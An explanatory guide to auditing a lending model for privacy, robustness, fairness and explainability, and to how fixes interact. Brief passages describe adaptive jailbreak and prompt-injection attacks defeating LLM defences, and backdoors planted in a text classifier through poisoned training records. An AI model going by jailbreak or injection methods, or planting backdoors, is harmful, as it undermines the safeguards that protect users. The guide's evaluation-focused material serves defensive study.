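1. The auditors choose a dataset and a record to plant in it.
2. For each run, a virtual coin toss decides whether to include the planted record.
3. They run the procedure and score how strongly the result suggests that the record was present.
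4. After many runs, they turn the scores into guesses and count the errors.
5. They calculate cautious estimates of the error rates and convert these into a lower bound on ε.

*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) is one of several attempts to audit privacy with a single training run, because training a large model hundreds of times is rarely practical.

Auditors must plant the records before training, so they cannot add this test once the lender has delivered a finished model. They must also choose the attack's cut-off before the final measurement. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* requires new, independent samples for that measurement, because the attack would look better than it is if it were measured on the same samples used to choose the cut-off.

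### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may mean only that the attack was too weak.

The more often an attack succeeds against flawed systems, the more reassuring its failure is. Suppose the auditors think there is an even chance that the loan model has a serious weakness. If their attack finds such weaknesses 30% of the time, a failed attack lowers the probability only from 50% to 41%. If it finds them 95% of the time, a failed attack lowers the probability to about 5%. Published results rarely include this detection rate.

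The record of past defences suggests that they have often been less robust than they first appeared. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes how researchers re-examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted in 2018. Seven of them worked by disrupting the calculations that attacks rely on, and the researchers got around all seven. A later group broke all 13 of the defences it tested. Both groups used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that many apparently reliable models did significantly worse when researchers tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four complementary attacks.

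Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). The original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The paper concludes that a thorough evaluation should include human attackers as well as automated ones, which makes it more expensive.

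Privacy tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examined defences against the reconstruction of training data. New defences had appeared to protect privacy when researchers tested them with fixed attacks and settings, but simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially more information.

Attacks can also fail for mundane reasons. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, blame unreliable results on mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. An auditor who stops a search after 20 steps when it needed 200 will overestimate the model's robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) relays a 2019 checklist that addresses several of these problems. Researchers who follow it adapt their attacks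 to the defence, use several kinds of attack, and check that each search has stopped improving before they end it.

Auditors can estimate the detection rate by first trying the attack on a system with a known weakness, as Shoeibi and colleagues did when they planted artificial changes in their loan data. For the privacy test, the lender's developers could deliberately train a copy of the loan model to memorise its training data. If the membership attack fails on that copy, its failure on the real model is almost no evidence of privacy. If the attack identifies most of the copy's training records, a failure on the real model is more reassuring, though a model that memorises only a few customers would be harder to detect.

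## How are fairness and explainability tested?

Auditors test fairness by comparing a model's decisions about different groups or about similar individuals. They don't have to attack the model to do this, and once they have the decisions, outcomes and group memberships, the calculations take minutes. Choosing the measure is harder, because the same decisions can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. Auditors test explainability by checking whether the stated reasons for a decision match what the model did, and whether anyone can act on those reasons.

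### Measures that compare groups

The figures below come from the loan model's decisions on the 1,000 held-out applicants. Each difference is group B's rate minus group A's, so a negative number means that group A gets more of the benefit. This is the convention in *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes an open-source library of fairness measures.

| Measure | What auditors compare | Group A | Group B | Result |
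|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Approval rates, by subtraction | 60% | 45% | −0.15 |
| Impact ratio | Approval rates, by division | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Equal opportunity difference | True positive rates | 80% | 70% | −0.10 |
| False positive rate difference | False positive rates | 13.3% | 7.5% | −0.058 |
| Average odds difference | Average of the two differences above | | | −0.079 |
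| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who repay | 93.3% | 93.3% | No gap |

The impact ratio is below 0.80, so the loan model fails the lender's fairness criterion. In the Rules of the City of New York, *§ 5-300 Definitions* defines the ratio the same way for hiring tools. For tools that produce a score instead of a decision, the section replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

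The average odds difference is ½ × [(0.075 − 0.133) + (0.70 − 0.80)], or about −0.079. A weakness of this measure is that the two gaps can cancel out. If the approval rate were 10 percentage points lower for group B's good borrowers and 10 points higher for its bad ones, the average would be zero, even though the model would be much less accurate for group B. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) avoids this by taking the larger of the two gaps, which is 0.10 for the loan model.

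Part of the gap in approvals reflects a difference in base rates, the shares of applicants who repaid, which were 70% in group A and 60% in group B. If the model had group A's true and false positive rates in both groups, it would still approve only 53.3% of group B. So 6.7 of the 15 points come from the base rates. The other 8.3 arise because the model approves group B applicants less often than group A applicants with the same repayment outcome.

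The main objection to using approval rates alone is that even a perfect model, which approved exactly the people who repay, would have a statistical parity difference of −0.10 and an impact ratio of 0.86. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, add that a lender could equalise approval rates by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They instead propose equal opportunity, which requires that people who will repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

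Auditors can test for equal opportunity only if they know who repaid. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that statistical parity doesn't require data on outcomes, which helps explain why many legal and professional frameworks use it.

### Comparing similar individuals

A model can satisfy any group measure and still treat two nearly identical applicants differently. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define individual fairness as a limit on this:

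D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

d(x, y) measures how different applicants x and y are for the purposes of the decision, and D measures how different their chances of each result are. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. A fixed decision threshold breaks this rule, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it have approval chances of 100% and 0%. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow decisions to be partly random. For an ordinary lender, auditors can apply the rule to scores instead.

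The similarity measure, d, is difficult to choose. For example, two applicants with equal incomes may have lived at their addresses for different lengths of time, and someone has to decide whether that matters. Dwork and colleagues describe justifying the choice of measure as one of the most challenging parts of their approach, and suggest that a regulator could impose a measure or a civil rights organisation could propose one.

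Perhaps for this reason, developers seldom test individual fairness. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 public code repositories that use fairness libraries and found that developers concentrated on group measures and struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own setting. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 62 open-source fairness tools and found that only 32% had active maintainers, so a tool's results are worth checking by hand on a small table like the one above.

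### Why a model cannot satisfy every measure

The best-known dispute over fairness measures concerns COMPAS, a tool used in American courts. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they had to be. For any yes-or-no prediction,

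FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

where p is the base rate and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive predictions that prove correct. For the loan model, PPV is the share of approved applicants who repay, and the figures fit exactly:

- Group A: 0.70/0.30 × 0.067/0.933 × 0.80 = 0.133
- Group B: 0.60/0.40 × 0.067/0.933 × 0.70 = 0.075

If PPV is the same in both groups but p differs, the groups cannot have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. If the lender kept PPV at 93.3% and raised group B's false positive rate to group A's 13.3%, group B's true positive rate would have to be 124%, which is impossible. The lender could instead give group B both of group A's error rates, but then only 90% of the people it approved in group B would repay. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the same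 conflict was unavoidable.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their first condition is calibration by group, under which a score of 0.9 means the same chance of repaying in both groups. The other two conditions concern errors. People who repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. All three conditions can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Even coming close to satisfying all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a loan officer's scores as well as a model's.

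Equal approval rates also conflict with equal error rates. In an invented example from Bargh and colleagues, a bank preselects mortgage applicants. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. In one case, both groups have the same selection rate and the same error rates, but only because the bank selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, which is no better than a lottery. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), when base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect score can fully satisfy at most one of three notions of fairness: equal score distributions, equal error rates, and scores with the same meaning in each group.

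There are two apparent ways around these results. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) applies calibration to the scores and equal error rates to the decisions, which are separate outputs. This avoids the conflict between the two requirements, but Chouldechova's equation implies that the share of approved applicants who repay would generally still differ between groups. Developers can also resample their data until the base rates match. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a warning about this from Sariola and colleagues. They found that resampled hiring data seemed to reach parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from field experiments.

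### Choosing the measure during scoping

Because the measures conflict, almost any lender could find one that its model passes. This lender could point out that 93.3% of approved applicants repay in both groups, and that similar shares of refused applicants would have repaid (35% in group A and 32.7% in group B). A critic could answer that applicants who would repay are one and a half times as likely to be refused if they are in group B. Both are right about the figures, so more testing will not settle which measure to use. The auditors and the lender have to choose one during scoping, before either knows which will favour the model.

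The choice of fairness measure should depend on the harm that a mistake causes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three examples. If a positive test only leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most. If it leads to detention, a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, so false positive rates matter more. A doctor who applies one threshold to everybody's clinical score needs that score to be calibrated.

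The harms listed during scoping for the lender included rejecting applicants who would have repaid. The true positive rate measures this directly, so the auditors should also have set a limit on the gap in this rate, alongside the one on the impact ratio. The impact ratio is still useful because it also covers applicants whose outcomes nobody knows. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking the base rates before relying on approval rates. Here, that check would have shown that a perfect model has an impact ratio of 0.86, not 1.

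Adding more measures does not solve the problem either. Smola and Smola prove that a model can pass any finite list of criteria and still fail another, as long as the two groups' data differ. Their standard is very strict, since it counts any difference in the data as potential unfairness, including a difference in income that a lender may have good reason to consider. But their result is still a good reason for auditors to report which measures a model passed rather than simply call it fair.

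### Intersecting groups

A model can treat women and older people acceptably on average and still treat older women badly. Auditors should therefore examine combinations of characteristics, but the groups quickly become very small as more characteristics are combined.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how large a group must be for a disparity to be statistically significant. If a model refuses 40% of all applicants, close to the loan model's 43%, a group of ten must have at least eight refusals for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the model refuses 90%, even a group with no approvals must have at least 35 members for the difference to be significant. A real disparity in a smaller group can therefore go unproven, and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) gives the same caution about its own method.

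The largest gaps between groups are often the least certain. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, the gap between combinations of race and insurance type averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, larger than for any single characteristic. But the smallest combined groups had only 30 to 45 patients, and the researchers had not planned a significance test for them, so they did not present the gaps as findings. Tomar shows how much of a change in such gaps can be noise. When a change to a model narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it worsened results across combinations of the two 69.9% of the time. Rerunning the unmodified model with a different random seed and sample also worsened those results 55.0% of the time, by the same count.

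Auditors who test combinations of traits also need to know what gap the separate effects would produce. Suppose that belonging to group B lowers an applicant's chance of approval by 15 points and being over 60 lowers it by 10. If these effects add up, applicants over 60 in group B will be 25 points behind younger applicants outside it. Many audits would report this as a special effect of the combination because 25 is larger than either 15 or 10. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) compare each combination with the sum of the separate effects. They conclude that much of the intersectional bias reported in audits of language models can arise without any special effect, although a small part remains that the sum does not explain. This comparison helps auditors find the cause of a gap but does not excuse it, since the older applicants in group B are 25 points behind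 either way.

### When group membership is unknown

If the lender has not recorded group membership, auditors may estimate it, but even fairly accurate estimates can reverse a result. Suppose the auditors' estimates are right for 92% of the loan applicants. They assign 40 members of each group to the other group, and these errors are unrelated to the model's decisions. The estimated approval rates are then 48% for group B and 59.25% for group A, so the impact ratio is 0.81 and the model passes, although its true ratio is 0.75.

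Errors in estimated race can exaggerate a gap rather than shrink it if they are related to the decisions being audited. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) linked about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose race was on record, to average car insurance premiums for people of their age and sex in their postal area. Premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters when using recorded race, but $3.42 higher when using race estimated from names and addresses. Mixing up the groups would by itself have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the errors also followed neighbourhood patterns in premiums, which raised it. For Hispanic voters, the estimated gap was slightly too low, at $3.32 instead of $3.55.

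Auditors therefore cannot assume that an estimated gap is cautious. Xin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that auditors who rely on proxies alone can generally find only a range for the true gap. Asking a random sample of applicants to state their group would narrow the range, because the auditors could then measure how often the proxies give the wrong group and whether those errors are related to the model's decisions.

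Tomar's results on missing data are more encouraging, but they cover only labels missing during training. Hiding some or all of the group labels from five training methods changed which method an audit recommended 37.3% of the time, while rerunning the audit with complete labels changed it 53.8% of the time. Tomar kept all the labels for measuring the results, which auditors with incomplete data cannot do.

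### Readable models and added explanations

Some models are explainable by design. The small logistic regression that the auditors used as a baseline adds up weighted values for income, existing debt and past missed payments, so anyone can see how much each one counts. The lender's own model is more complex and needs a separate method to explain its outputs afterwards. Koshiyama and colleagues call these two kinds of explanation intrinsic and post-facto. Auditors have to test a post-facto explanation because it is an approximation and can misdescribe the model, whereas an intrinsic explanation is the model itself.

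Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all applicants, for example by ranking the inputs that affect scores most. Koshiyama and colleagues expect mainly researchers and designers to use it. A local explanation covers one decision, which is what a refused applicant or a court needs. Under a 1974 law, American credit agencies have long given applicants a list of reasons, usually no more than four.

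### Attribution and counterfactuals

Feature attribution divides a score among the model's inputs. Suppose the lender's threshold is 0.60 and one applicant scores 0.45, while a reference applicant with average values scores 0.75. The refused applicant has a low income and has moved recently, and is otherwise average. The auditors run the model on all four combinations:

| | Average time at address | Applicant's time at address |
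|---|---|---|
| Average income | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Applicant's income | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The applicant's income lowers the score by 0.10 if the auditors change it first and by 0.15 if they change it second, for an average of 0.125. The recent move lowers the score by 0.15 if they change it first and by 0.20 if they change it second, for an average of 0.175. The two averages add up to the whole difference of 0.30. These averages are called Shapley values, and a popular tool, SHAP, estimates them for models with many inputs, where trying every order would take too long. Another tool, LIME, makes small changes to one applicant's data and fits a simple model to the resulting scores.

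A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. The auditors search for the smallest change to the application that brings the score up to the threshold, without altering anything the applicant can't change, such as age. In the example, an average income would raise the score to 0.60, which is just enough. Staying longer at the same address would also work. Most refusals have several counterfactuals, and the lender's choice of which one to send affects what the applicant does next.

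### Testing the explanations

The lender's three criteria do not cover explainability, so the auditors can report findings on it but not a pass or a fail. A suitable criterion would have required the frozen model to approve at least 95% of refused applications once the auditors make the change named in each explanation.

A faithfulness test checks whether an explanation matches what the model does. For attributions, the auditors replace the highest-ranked input with its average value and check that the score moves more than when they replace a lower-ranked one. In the example, replacing the time at address raises the score by 0.20 and replacing the income raises it by 0.15, so the ranking is right. The amounts differ from the attributions of 0.175 and 0.125 because the effect of each input depends on the value of the other.

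Some explanations are simple models trained to imitate the original model, and auditors measure how often the two agree. Suppose the imitation matches the loan model for 774 of the 800 applicants in group A and 176 of the 200 in group B. Overall agreement would be 95%, even though the explanation is wrong for 12% of group B.

To test whether explanations are stable, the auditors explain the same decision several times, and then explain decisions about nearly identical applicants. If the main reason changes between runs on the same application, the explanation method is too noisy to use. A change between two similar applicants is harder to interpret, because the model itself may treat them differently. In that case the explanation is faithful, and the auditors need to examine the model.

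How useful an explanation is depends on who has to act on it. The auditors could insert errors into the income field of some applications and ask loan officers to find the affected decisions, giving half the officers only the scores and the other half the scores with explanations. They should count the errors found rather than ask the officers how much they liked the explanations, because a convincing explanation can persuade an officer to accept a wrong decision. For applicants, a fair test is whether they can say what they would need to change to be approved.

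### Tracing the loan gap to a feature

Auditors cannot determine from the fairness measures why group B's true positive rate is lower. Hardt and colleagues prove that different causes can produce identical statistics on groups, decisions and outcomes, so auditors have to look at the inputs.

The auditors start with the applicants whom the model refused although they repaid, 36 in group B and 112 in group A. Suppose time at address has the most negative attribution for 20 of the 36 (56%) but only 22 of the 112 (20%). It may then contribute to the gap between the groups' true positive rates. To test this, the auditors give every applicant the average time at address and rerun the frozen model. If it now approves 8 of the 36, group B's true positive rate rises from 70% to 76.7%. If group A's stays at 80%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3.3, which is much stronger evidence than the attributions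 alone.

The auditors still have to ask whether the lender has a good reason to use the feature. If recent movers default more often in both groups, the feature helps predict risk. But if they default more often only in group A, the model has learned a pattern from the majority and applied it to people for whom it doesn't hold. Koshiyama and colleagues write that common sources of bias include small samples of minorities and features that are less informative for them.

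### Explanations that hide unfairness

A lender can hide the role of time at address without falsifying anything, because attributions depend on the reference applicant. If the lender chooses a reference with an average income but a recent move, which it could defend as typical of group B, the reference score is 0.60 instead of 0.75. The refused applicant's score is 0.15 below this new reference score, and the method attributes the whole difference to income and none to time at address. The model and the decision have not changed. Auditors should therefore fix the reference before they see any attributions and use the same one for both groups.

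A dishonest lender could go further by using a second model to mislead auditors. Attribution tools often query a model with combinations of values that no real applicant has, such as an age of 20 and 30 years at one address. The lender's system could detect these queries and answer them with a harmless model that ignores addresses, while still using addresses for real applications. The tool would then accurately explain the harmless model instead of the one that decides real applications. Auditors who see only yes-or-no answers are unlikely to notice, as in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues. The lender could also train many simple imitations of its model and publish the one that looks fairest.

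None of these tricks changes the impact ratio of 0.75, because the ratio is calculated from decisions on real records. When a reassuring explanation conflicts with a measured gap, auditors should trust the measurement and investigate the explanation. They can run the explanation method on the frozen file themselves, restrict it to realistic inputs, and check that the model they are explaining reproduces the decisions in the lender's logs.

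### Explanation tests before or after fairness tests

Running explanation tests before measuring a gap between groups produces false leads, though it might also point to inputs nobody had suspected. If the model has 30 inputs and the auditors compare each one's attributions between groups at the 5% significance level, they should expect one or two apparent differences by chance even if there are no real ones. They also wouldn't know whether a real difference affected decisions.

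Measuring fairness first takes little time, and it gives the auditors particular refusals to examine. If there is no gap between groups, they can spend less effort on diagnosis. It is still worth producing a global explanation early, while inspecting the model, because an input such as payment reminders at the top of the ranking would reveal leakage. Explanations should come first when the lender has no group data and the auditors cannot estimate it well. They can at least show whether the model relies on inputs, such as postcodes, that are likely to differ between groups.

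## What happens after a failed test, and does the order of fixes matter?

After a failed test, someone has to find the cause, choose a mitigation, make the change and retest the system. A mitigation can change the data, the training, the model's outputs or the way people use them. It can also affect the results of tests the system had already passed, so retesting only the failed criterion is not enough.

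### Finding the cause

The loan model's impact ratio is 0.75, below the required 0.80. The auditors should first check that the test is correct, because wrong group labels alone can move the ratio across 0.80. They then look for the cause. The explanation tests already point to time at address as a partial cause, since giving every applicant the average time reversed only 8 of the 36 wrong refusals in group B.

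The right repair depends on why the model uses this input. If recent movers default more often only in group A, more data on group B would help. If they do so in both groups, removing the input would discard useful information and probably lower accuracy. If the addresses are out of date, the lender should correct them and leave the model's design alone. Some of the gap in approvals would probably remain after any of these repairs, because the groups' base rates differ.

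### Choosing a fix

| Where | What the lender could do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect more records of group B applicants who moved recently, or give the existing ones more weight | New loans take months to show who repays |
| Training | Retrain without time at address, or penalise unequal approval rates during training | The result is a new model, which needs a full retest |
| Outputs | Lower the decision threshold for group B | Two applicants with the same score can get different decisions |
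| Use | Have loan officers review refusals of recent movers | Officers may be slow or inconsistent |

Suppose the lender chooses the quickest option and lowers the decision threshold for group B until the model approves ten more held-out applicants, eight of whom repaid their loans.

| | Group B before | Group B after | Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 45% | 50% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 76.7% | 80% |
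| False positive rate | 7.5% | 10% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of approved applicants who repaid | 93.3% | 92% | 93.3% |

The impact ratio rises to 50/60, or 0.83, and the model meets the criterion. Of the ten newly approved applicants, eight repaid and two didn't, so the number of correct decisions rises from 814 to 820. Accuracy improves because the old threshold was too strict for group B, although fairness fixes often reduce accuracy somewhat. The lender does take on more risk, since the new applicants' 80% repayment rate is lower than the 93.3% rate among those it was already approving.

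Group-specific thresholds may be unlawful in lending, even if the results look good. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits credit discrimination on several grounds, including race and sex, and a lender that required different scores from men and women would struggle to defend the practice. The lender should get legal advice before anyone starts a retest.

Lowering the threshold for everyone would avoid this problem but might not fix the ratio. If the lower threshold let in 10 more applicants from group B and 30 more from group A, the approval rates would be 50% and 63.75%, and the ratio would be only 0.78. A lender that cannot use group-specific thresholds may therefore have to retrain the model, which takes longer and requires more retesting. This example assumes that the law allows the lender to use group-specific thresholds.

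### Why the retest needs new applicants

The ratio of 0.83 comes from the same 1,000 applicants that the lender used to choose the threshold, so it probably overstates the improvement. The lender kept lowering the threshold until enough of these applicants crossed it, and 10 of the 200 in group B happened to have scores between the new threshold and the old one. If only 5 in every 200 future group B applicants have such scores, the model will approve 47.5% of them, and the ratio will be 0.79.

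Repeated attempts make this worse, because each time a fix fails on the held-out applicants, the developers learn something about those applicants and adjust the next fix to suit them. After enough rounds, the held-out data become a kind of training data, even if nobody trained the model on them directly.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way around this in *The reusable holdout*. The developers never see the held-out records. They send each question, such as how accurate a revised model is, to a program that computes the answer on both the training and held-out data. If the two answers are close, the program returns the training answer, which reveals very little about the held-out records. If they differ by more than a set margin, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. As in differential privacy, the noise limits how much the developers can learn about individual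 records, and so how closely they can fit a model to them. The program also limits how many noisy answers it gives.

The method works best with large datasets, but Group B has only 200 held-out applicants. Noise strong enough to hide individuals could easily exceed the gap between 0.75 and 0.80.

A simpler solution is to choose the fix using one set of data and judge it using another. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), a benchmark of fairness fixes, used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for adjusting any fix applied to the model's outputs, and 20% for the final measurement. The lender could split its 1,000 applicants in a similar way, but that would leave even fewer people from group B in each part. Testing on new applicants would be better. The auditors can retest the impact ratio as soon as enough people have applied, but they will have to wait to see who repays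 before they can retest accuracy. They should also record how many fixes the lender tried, because a pass is weaker evidence after many attempts.

### Whether auditors can judge their own repairs

Auditors who design a repair have a stake in its success. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and their professional codes restrict work that creates it.

The threat to the auditors' independence grows as they become more involved in the fix. Reporting that time at address contributes to the gap is ordinary audit work. Listing possible fixes adds little risk if the lender chooses among them. Auditors who recommend a particular threshold, or write the code for it, will have to admit their own mistake if the retest fails.

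An auditor's stake in the result matters more when the retest requires more judgement. The impact ratio is a simple division, so if the criterion and the test data are fixed in advance, an auditor with a stake in the result will get the same number as anyone else. Deciding what else to retest leaves more room for bias, because auditors who designed the new threshold may be reluctant to check whether it made decisions less stable or exposed who belongs to group B.

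Auditors who design a fix can therefore still calculate whether it met the criterion, but they should not be the only ones to decide whether it did harm. They should list the retests before the repair starts, and someone who took no part in the repair should run them. A second team from the same firm is better than nothing, although both teams depend on the same client. If no one else is available, the audit report should disclose that the same people designed and judged the fix.

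### How a fix for one risk changes others

Developers usually design a defence against one risk, but it can raise or lower others. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed research on these side effects and proposed that two properties of trained models explain most of them. One is overfitting, which they measure as the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. The other is memorisation of individual records. A lending model, for example, has memorised a borrower if it predicts that borrower's outcome correctly only when the borrower's record was in the training data. The two properties can occur separately. A model can memorise a few unusual borrowers and still be as accurate on new applicants as on its training data.

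One way to predict a defence's side effects is to look for something that both the defence and another risk depend on. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, increases the difference between how a model behaves on training records and how it behaves on other records. Membership inference attacks exploit this difference, so adversarial training should make them easier, and it did in the surveyed experiments. The effect is smaller with larger training sets and greater in models with more parameters.

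Duddu, Szyller and Asokan report that their method agrees with most of the published findings. That agreement is weaker support than it sounds because they built the method from much of the same literature. They also used the method to predict two side effects that nobody had studied, and their experiments confirmed both.

This side effect could make the lender's model fail the privacy test it had passed. Under the most damaging income errors, the model's accuracy was only 73.4%, and adversarial training would be an obvious way to improve it. But the membership attack already guessed correctly on 1,090 of 2,000 records, and the privacy criterion allows at most 1,100. Eleven more correct guesses would exceed that limit.

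Differential privacy has the opposite problem. It makes membership inference harder, but it also tends to widen the gap in accuracy between large and small groups. Private training limits the influence of each record, so a model can still learn a pattern that appears in many records but may fail to learn one that appears in only a few. According to the survey, stronger privacy makes the gap worse. Group B is only a fifth of the lender's held-out applicants. If its share of the training data is similar, private training could widen the gap that the lender has just narrowed.

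The size of a side effect can depend heavily on the circumstances. Waheed and colleagues tested whether private training also protects a language model against a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants by inserting altered records into the training data. The model learned to classify short texts from 67,349 examples. With 67 altered records, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time on the undefended model and only 2.0% of the time on one trained with strong privacy (an ε of 1). With 673 altered records, the attack succeeded half the time despite the private training, and with 3,367 it succeeded 98.6% of the time.

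This is because differential privacy protects much less against a large group of similar records than against a single one. An auditor who had tried only the smallest or only the largest attack would have reached the wrong general conclusion. Strong privacy also reduced accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points.

Some side effects are negligible. When Waheed and colleagues applied adversarial training to a model of census records, an attack that guessed people's sex improved from 65.1% to 67.4% at most, and one that guessed their race improved from 58.6% to 60.6%. Both changes were below the five-point threshold the researchers had set for significance. Published lists of side effects can therefore help auditors choose what to retest, but auditors still have to measure the effects themselves.

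### Fairness fixes and privacy

Studies differ on whether making a model fairer exposes its training data. Chang and Shokri found that membership inference worked better on models after a fairness fix, but they mainly tested decision trees. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that it worked less well after a fairness fix on neural networks that classify photographs of faces.

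In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise smiles on photographs in which one sex outnumbered the other nine to one. A fairness fix then reduced the gap in error rates between men and women, measured by equalised odds, from 21.7% to 5.6%, and raised accuracy from 87.6% to 90.5%. Standard attacks also became less accurate. Membership inference was right 59.8% of the time before the fix and 53.2% afterwards. The accuracy of an attack that guessed a person's sex from the model's output fell from 56.5% to 47.5%, about the level of chance.

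The results changed when the attacker could see the outputs of both the original model and the repaired one. Membership inference was then right 60.6% of the time, slightly more than before the fix, and the attack that guessed a person's sex was right 75.2% of the time. The researchers explain that the fix tended to lower the model's confidence for the majority group and raise it for the minority, so the change in a person's score is a clue to their group. The same pattern appeared in two other sets of photographs, though in one the accuracy of guessing sex rose only from 51.9% to 53.4%.

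The lender's new threshold has the same weakness in a simpler form. Suppose an applicant was refused before the change and approved afterwards on an identical application. Only the threshold for group B has changed, so anyone who sees both decisions knows that the applicant belongs to group B. A retest of the repaired model alone would miss this.

The simplest protection is to stop giving out the old model's results. The lender may need to keep the old model as a record for auditors, but it can restrict who can query it. Tian and colleagues also tried training the smile classifier with strong differential privacy (an ε of 0.85), and the combined attack on sex fell from 75.2% to 57.3%. For the lender, differential privacy would bring back the risk of lower accuracy for group B.

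### When one defence cancels another

Some defences stop working altogether when developers combine them. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) describes two conditions under which this happens.

**The later defence removes something that the earlier one relies on.** A developer can watermark a model by adding training records with a hidden pattern and a false label. If a rival's model gives the same false label to inputs with that pattern, the developer has evidence of copying. The watermark is a backdoor that the developer planted, so a later defence that removes backdoors will also remove the watermark.

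**A later defence can override an earlier one.** If developers train a model to be robust and then retrain all of it to be fair, the second round of training can undo the gains in robustness.

The researchers turned these conditions into a procedure for predicting conflicts without running experiments. The first step is to check whether the two defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training). If they do, the procedure predicts a conflict whenever the later defence changes the whole model or dataset. If they act at different stages, it predicts a conflict only when the later defence removes a weakness that the earlier one uses.

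They compared this procedure with a simpler rule, under which two defences are compatible if they act at different stages and conflict if they act at the same one. They scored both methods by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that each method identified correctly.

| | Compatible pairs identified | Conflicting pairs identified | Balanced accuracy |
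|---|---|---|---|
| 8 known pairs, procedure | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| 8 known pairs, simple rule | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| 30 new pairs, procedure | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| 30 new pairs, simple rule | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |

The eight known pairs came from earlier research that was also used to design the procedure, so the 30 new pairs are a fairer test. The paper's headline figure for the new pairs is 86% rather than 81% because, after comparing the predictions with the results, the researchers tried other settings for all eight conflicting pairs. One conflict that the procedure had missed disappeared, which turned a wrong prediction into a right one. The 81% is the better measure of how well the procedure predicts results for defences with their usual settings. Either way, the procedure did much better than the simple rule, which identified none of the conflicts.

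One of the conflicts that the procedure missed shows the risk of adding a fix late. An adversarially trained model correctly classified 37.4% of face photographs under attack. When the researchers pruned such a model, removing some of its parameters to eliminate possible backdoors, its accuracy under attack fell to zero. Changing the settings did not help. They suspect the parameters that stored the backdoor were also needed for robustness. A team that retested only for backdoors would have judged the repair successful and missed the loss of robustness.

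It is not clear how well the procedure would work for a lender. The main experiments used two sets of images. When the researchers turned to census records, they could apply only 4 of their 11 defences, which left two pairs to test, and the procedure predicted both results correctly. They did not test adjusting the threshold for each group, because a fix of that type had not worked on their images. The procedure predicts only whether two defences conflict, not how much protection or accuracy each one loses. The researchers also tested each pair in only one order, so the results do not show whether the combinations that failed would have worked in the reverse order.

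### Putting privacy before fairness

A mathematical reason to apply differential privacy before a fairness fix is that later processing cannot weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the original records again. Developers can therefore use private methods to generate artificial records, train a model on them, and then correct the model for fairness. A fairness fix has no similar guarantee against later changes, so private training after it may reopen the gap between groups.

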